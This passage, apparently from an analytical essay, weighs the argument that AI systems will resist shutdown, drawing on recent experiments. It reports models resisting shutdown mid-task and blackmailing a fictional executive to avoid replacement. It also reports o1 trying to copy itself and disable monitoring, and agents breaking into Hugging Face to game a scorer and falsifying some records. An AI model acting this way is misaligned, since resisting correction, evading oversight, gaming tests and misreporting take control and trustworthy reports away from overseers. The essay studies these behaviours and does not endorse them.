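Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show that a system with goals will defy a clear request. But a system that would obey every request might still try to stop people from making one, like the system with the penalty for resisting. A dog that expects to hear "drop it" may similarly carry its find behind the sofa before anyone can say it. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem also requires that a system not prevent requests, so obeying them solves only part of the problem.

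His argument also depends on what the system cares about. News that people fear a disaster will influence a system only if it would count the disaster as a loss. Thorstad is right that anyone who expects the system to be indifferent to human welfare has to defend that expectation, but anyone who expects it to heed the warning also has to explain where its concern comes from, just as the dog's letting go of things is explained by its owner's training.

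### When carrying on would be catastrophic

Thorstad focuses mainly on the argument that AI might cause human extinction because people couldn't switch it off. That argument requires agents to avoid shutdown even when carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe, so it isn't enough that they often avoid it. Such a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals they might have. For example, a machine whose goal was to increase a supermarket's profits would need shoppers. Thorstad thinks that supporters of the argument must therefore assume that the agents place no value on human welfare, or that their other goals often outweigh a catastrophe.

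The demand is reasonable, but it is weaker than it looks if the agent doesn't know it is about to cause a catastrophe. The supermarket's machine might cause one by mistake, and the value of having shoppers would give it no reason to stop unless someone could convince it of the danger. The predictor in the laboratory also has less to prove, because he only claims that the system will try to keep running. He would be right even if it did so only when nothing terrible was at stake.

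Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to show mathematically that trained agents will often avoid shutdown in new situations. Thorstad explains that they assume, roughly, that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that would have led to the best possible performance in training. They then describe a new situation in which the agent can shut down or move to other states, including one it can keep returning to. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for that recurring state produces a set under which shutdown is no longer best, provided the agent is patient enough. Both sets fit the training equally well, so shutdown is the best choice in at most half the cases, and adding more such states can make that share arbitrarily small.

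This has the same weakness as counting possible minds. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who finds someone's pet albino snake. The person could steal it, kill it or frighten children with it, but these extra options hardly make the person less likely to walk away. Similarly, an AI model that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes probably won't steal an albino one, because training teaches models about theft in general. The 2026 paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Knowing what an agent would do after most swaps of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has.

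Thorstad accepts that training may include too few requests to shut down, or too few situations in which something terrible could happen. Someone who predicts self-preservation can use this point without relying on the theorem. That person needs evidence that a system which obeys in familiar cases will stop obeying in unfamiliar ones, and researchers can look for it by testing systems in both kinds of case.

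### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

A laboratory may switch a system off to retrain it, which gives a system that wants to keep its present goals a further reason to resist. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that an agent must keep its goals to be rational about means, that is, about finding suitable ways to reach an end, whatever the end is.

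One critic explains Southan and colleagues' argument by adapting an example from their paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose all interest in the wall overnight. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and leaves the wall unfinished on the second because she no longer wants to finish it. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time. They don't predict that agents will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it.

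The critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* thinks that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be. The paper replies that rationality about means allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have. The critic answers that Marian is irrational because she passes up a necessary means to her goal, whether or not she still has the goal when the failure comes.

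Another participant described the disagreement with two formulas. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V₀ the agent's present standard for judging it, and V_t the standard it will have by then. An agent might try to maximise either of these sums:

- Σ V₀(s_t), which judges the whole future by the agent's present goal
- Σ V_t(s_t), which judges each moment by the goal the agent has at that moment

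An agent that maximises the first sum will protect its goal, because a later self with a different goal would probably do less to achieve its current one. An agent that maximises the second might prefer to switch to a very easy goal. The participant knew of no satisfactory formula for an agent that didn't care whether its goals changed.

The critics have the better argument about agents that want a particular result. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, she wants it to be blue on Tuesday even if she changes her mind before then. But someone who wants to finish a crossword may not mind losing interest halfway through. Southan thinks an AI could have final goals of this shallower kind.

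The participant with the formulas replied that AI would probably care about its goals more deeply, because humans do, present AI systems seem to a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but said his paper had a "narrow target", since it covers only what rationality about means requires. He pointed out that the reply depends on what AI will be like, whereas instrumental convergence was supposed to apply even to a superintelligence unlike anything we know. Both can therefore accept that AI might protect its goals by default without thinking that every rational agent must.

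The timing argument is about changing goals, and it would be hard to extend to shutdown. If it did extend, a novelist who wanted to finish her book could drink poison halfway through without making a mistake about means, because once dead she would no longer have the goal.

### What each side still has to show

A system with goals could protect itself in order to finish a project, even if nobody gave it a wish to live. A doubter who grants that the system has goals therefore has to show that ordinary training also gives it strong enough reasons to stop when asked, and that these reasons still prevail when a project matters more than any in its training. Obedience in a test is some evidence of this. She also needs evidence that the system won't hide problems from the people who might ask it to stop.

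Anyone who predicts self-preservation has to show that, under ordinary training, a system's reasons for staying on usually outweigh its reasons for accepting shutdown. They could test this by varying how much the system would gain by staying on. If it resists shutdown more often when its project matters more, and stops readily when another copy can finish the work, it is probably protecting itself as a means to completing the project. If it still resists after the project is over and nothing else depends on its staying on, instrumental convergence would not explain why.

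## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

To find out whether goals come with capability, researchers have to measure how hard a system pursues a goal separately from how good it is at the work. Suppose two systems do equally badly on a month-long project. One tried everything it could, while the other stopped at the first plausible answer, although it could have found a better one. Good results can mislead too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong aims may still look competent and helpful, because good behaviour can serve those aims.

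Researchers should also compare models that differ in capability but not in training. If one company's large model resists shutdown and another company's small model doesn't, the cause could be size or what each company rewarded, so the comparison could exaggerate the effect of size.

A test of whether a system values its existence for its own sake should leave it no task that survival would help it finish. The head of the laboratory could run such a test by waiting until the project was over and then switching the system off permanently. None of the experiments below meets all three conditions, though several meet one.

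### How hard models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from skill. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. To measure it, they compare the model's score with what random choices would achieve and with what the model could achieve by using its abilities fully:

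goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

A model scores 1 for goal-directedness if it does its best, even if its best is poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 centimetres, the model could reach 19 if it used its measuring skill fully, and it reaches 18. Its goal-directedness is 3/4, because it gained 3 of the 4 centimetres it could have gained over chance.

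To estimate the full-use score, the researchers tested each skill separately. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded how far off its estimates were. Each measurement contained a random error, so the model had to measure the block several times to get a good estimate. The researchers then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if its estimates were off by that much. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random mishaps and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it.

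Most of the eight Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in March and April 2025 did less than they could have done, even though the tasks never involved more than five blocks. Every model measured blocks fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

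Everitt and colleagues found no strong relation between capability and goal-directedness. GPT-4o, for example, built specified towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to decide what to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, so goal-directedness may be a fairly stable trait that doesn't simply follow from a model's ability.

This trait is persistence within an assigned task, which is the narrow reading of Soares's claim about wanting. The results count against the idea that even this modest kind of goal pursuit automatically keeps up with capability. But eight models are a small sample, their training differed, and the study left out reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies. Everitt and colleagues also note that they measured only the pursuit of goals in the prompt. A low score could even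 come from another goal, since a model trained to finish quickly would take fewer measurements. They expect developers to have plenty of incentives to train models to be more goal-directed, so training for long tasks could still link goal pursuit to capability by default.

### What capable models prefer

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for values that nobody had put in the prompt. Their group included Hendrycks, who had argued that competition would favour selfish AI. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of choosing the first.

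They then looked for utilities that would explain each model's choices. They gave every outcome a bell curve of possible values, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 2, y has a mean of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

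This description fitted models better if they scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The more capable models were also more decisive, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle one time in four, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

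Some of the answers look like self-regard. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. The questions gave the models no task that survival would help them finish, so they partly meet the third condition. But Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values. They also found that more capable models were less inclined to favour gaining power by force.

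The figures for GPT-4o come from curves fitted to many separate answers. The same method implied that the model would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. Perhaps the method reveals values that the model conceals, or perhaps it detects patterns in quick answers that would never affect what the model does. To find out, researchers would have to let models act on these preferences when doing so would make them perform worse on an assigned task.

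Training on similar text could explain much of the pattern. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of more capable models resembled each other, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. They believe the models do more than repeat biases because their preferences are so coherent. Coherence is evidence of structure, but a good actor also answers consistently in character. Preferences also don't always lead to action, since many people have firm opinions about which party should govern but never vote. A system can likewise have consistent preferences without having goals in the ordinary sense, as Shah argued about coherence theorems.

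The study is therefore good evidence that more capable models tend by default to have more consistent stated preferences, since this pattern appeared across many models whose developers had apparently not aimed for it. It is much weaker evidence of a default link between capability and autonomous goals, because hardly any of the tests required a model to pursue anything. The models also differed in training, so the study can't separate the effects of training from those of capability.

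### Whether errors point in one direction

If capable models had goals of their own, their failures might follow a pattern, because each would keep steering towards the same wrong result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, as with a clock that is always ten minutes fast. Variance measures how much the model's answers differ from one attempt to the next. The model's "error-incoherence" is its variance divided by its total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

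Hägele and colleagues usually ran each question at least thirty times on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models of the Qwen3 family. The tests covered science, general knowledge, software repairs and AI safety. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. This held even between long and short attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question, about being disconnected, differently nearly every time. A model with a settled wish to keep running would probably have been more consistent, unless it was hiding the wish.

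The Qwen3 models come closest to meeting the second condition, because they share an architecture and differ mainly in size. The larger models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were no more consistent or slightly less so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their ability to find the right direction improved faster than their ability to stay on course.

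Calling a model "more incoherent" can be misleading, because error-incoherence is variance's share of the error, and that share can rise while both squared bias and variance fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, which gives an error-incoherence of 25%. A larger model with 3 for each has an error-incoherence of 50%, although its errors are much smaller and its answers vary less. The larger model would be better at pursuing any given aim.

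The choice of tasks also limits what the study can show about unwanted goals. A model that misses a science question has probably just got it wrong, and nobody would expect its answer to reveal a secret aim. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks matched what people wanted. The predictor is most concerned about cases where training rewards the wrong thing, and Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent errors would come to dominate in those cases as models improve. They also found that averaging several attempts reduced variance. An agent in the real world can rarely undo an action and try again, but it can check its work, and a company that sells month-long projects will train it to do so.

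The results are good evidence against the idea that size alone makes a model pursue one goal steadily. They don't rule out a default link between capability and goals that comes from the way companies train agents. They also don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who found that capable models gave consistent answers when asked to reply with one letter. A model could have stable preferences in short answers and still act inconsistently over a hundred steps.

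### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Thorstad describes in detail a shutdown experiment published by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in 2026. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

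An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that Grok 4 should shut down even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they said that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

Palisade Research, which ran the experiment, released early results in 2025. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported it in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They varied what they told the model about shutdown and ran each version 1,000 times.

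| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after someone wipes it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes only after it has finished its task | 100% |

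The model complied immediately in 7% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted the other 93% as failures, but in those runs the model often just tried to save its results or hand in its answers early. In some runs, it tried to interfere with the shutdown even after the researchers had told it to comply. Its written reasoning in the failed runs was about completing the task or keeping its progress.

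OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each. A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of showing no resistance in 1,000 independent runs, so Gemini's rate of resistance in those versions is probably below 0.3%. But this figure applies only to those exact instructions, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda think resistance could plausibly return in a modified test.

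In the comments, one reader objected that instrumental convergence predicts the original behaviour. On this view, a model works out that staying on would help with its task, and allows shutdown only because it gives explicit instructions priority. The reader expected such reasoning to become stronger as companies train models on longer tasks, and doubted that people could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that explaining the results required only "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would stop its current task. He thought a general tendency towards self-preservation might also exist, but that this test gave no evidence of one.

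The reader is right that instrumental convergence required only the narrow kind. Omohundro, too, expected drives to appear unless someone counteracts them, and a clear instruction to put shutdown first does that. So the perfect scores in the third and fourth rows don't refute a default link. The first two rows give it some support, because ordinary instructions were enough to make the model put the task first in some runs, without anyone asking it to protect itself, though the goal it was protecting had been assigned to it.

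The last row is the best test so far of whether a model values its existence for its own sake, because the task was already finished. The predictor can reply that the model still had an instruction to obey, and that it may have had a wish to continue that was weaker than its obedience. This is possible, but a wish that weak would be hard to detect and would rarely cause trouble. The result counts against the claim that models value their own existence for its own sake by default, at least in these three models.

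*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports Palisade's finding that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. This could reflect a fear of death, but a model that cares only about its task would also have more reason to resist, because it could never return to finish the task. Palisade could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the same warning after the task was done.

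Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. The models weren't about to do any serious harm, it was a single study of a single task, most of the resistance to shutdown came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in Google DeepMind's test. The first two are sound. The third holds only for runs in which the models were told to allow shutdown, because without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs. The fourth doesn't apply to Grok 4, which Google DeepMind did not test. Grok 4 and GPT-5 are both very capable models, but they come from different companies and behaved differently, which suggests that stubborn resistance depends on training and doesn't follow from capability alone.

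It is also unclear how the models interpreted the shutdown message. In runs without a warning, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge in a third of the cases where it failed to comply at once. With a warning, there were fewer such failures, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of them. A model may resist shutdown because it treats it as a puzzle, and it has little reason to resist if it has correctly inferred that nobody will really wipe it.

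### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment by Lynch and colleagues. Chin describes how they gave sixteen models from several companies a business task and access to a fictional firm's emails. Each model could read in the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

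Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced blackmail but did not stop it, so unclear instructions are a poorer explanation here than in the maths test. But Lynch and colleagues had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their goals, and had not seen such behaviour in real use. Thorstad accepts that the experiment suggests some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies that we can learn much from this about whether they would resist when carrying on would cause a catastrophe.

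Imitation may explain part of the result. An email about an affair, a threat and an end-of-day deadline are common in thrillers, and a model trained on many thrillers can predict what usually comes next. Claude blackmailed the executive much more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real than when it suspected a test, which makes it less likely that the model was only playing along with an exercise. This doesn't rule out imitation, because a model imitating a thriller character might also treat the situation as real.

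Chin reports that Anthropic later trained Claude on many examples of safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI, and that the rate of blackmail in its test fell from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models rarely or never blackmail in the original test, though they might recognise it because it is so well known. If stories about good AI helped, stories about bad AI may have contributed to the problem, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

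Chin thinks the same motive will show up in other ways, and he mentions four more kinds of misconduct that Anthropic found in tests of its agents, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. But the misconduct may not all come from one motive, since an agent that helps with fraud looks too obedient, while one that blackmails its boss is not obedient enough.

An earlier test shows that the wording of a goal can affect how often a model tries to disable oversight. In December 2024, Apollo Research told OpenAI's model o1 to pursue a goal very strongly and let it discover that it was going to be replaced. The model tried to copy itself in about 2% of the tests and to disable the system monitoring it in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it still tried to disable oversight in fewer than 1% of tests. Apollo described these as tests of what the model could do and did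 not claim that it normally behaves this way.

These experiments establish a contingent link but give little support to a default link, because the researchers built the scenarios to make misconduct tempting. The researchers could test for self-regard by telling a model that its assigned goal will still be pursued after it is replaced. If the model still blackmailed the executive, protecting the goal would be a much less likely reason.

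### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which nobody had planned. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' motives for METR and Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how an automated program would score them, so that they could get it to pass them, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

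The agents' behavior is best described as pursuing a distorted version of an assigned goal. OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks in the intended way, but they sought a passing score by other means. Reinforcement learning could explain this without any deeper motive. If the agents also sought scores in ordinary work, where nobody had asked them to, the pursuit of scores would be an autonomous goal. Christiano thought that this kind of training might well produce a desire for reward. The incident alone can't confirm that it did, because all the agents were taking a test.

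Self-regard is a poor explanation for the incident. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, and even ended their own runs, to get information that might help the others. A system that cared mainly about its own continuation would not have done this, though one that cared about its copies might have. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. Nobody had assigned this, so it is the part of the incident that looks most like an autonomous goal. But the agents expected the shared work to be useful for their tasks, some were pressured by others to take part, and a model can learn how team members behave from human writing.

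The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not have fully revealed their motives. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records they examined. The incident is still better evidence about ordinary development than the blackmail experiment, because nobody had scripted a scenario to tempt the agents. It shows that current training can produce agents that pursue a distorted goal with great persistence. To find out whether agents do this by default, researchers would need to know how often similar agents behave this way when their tasks are possible and not scored.
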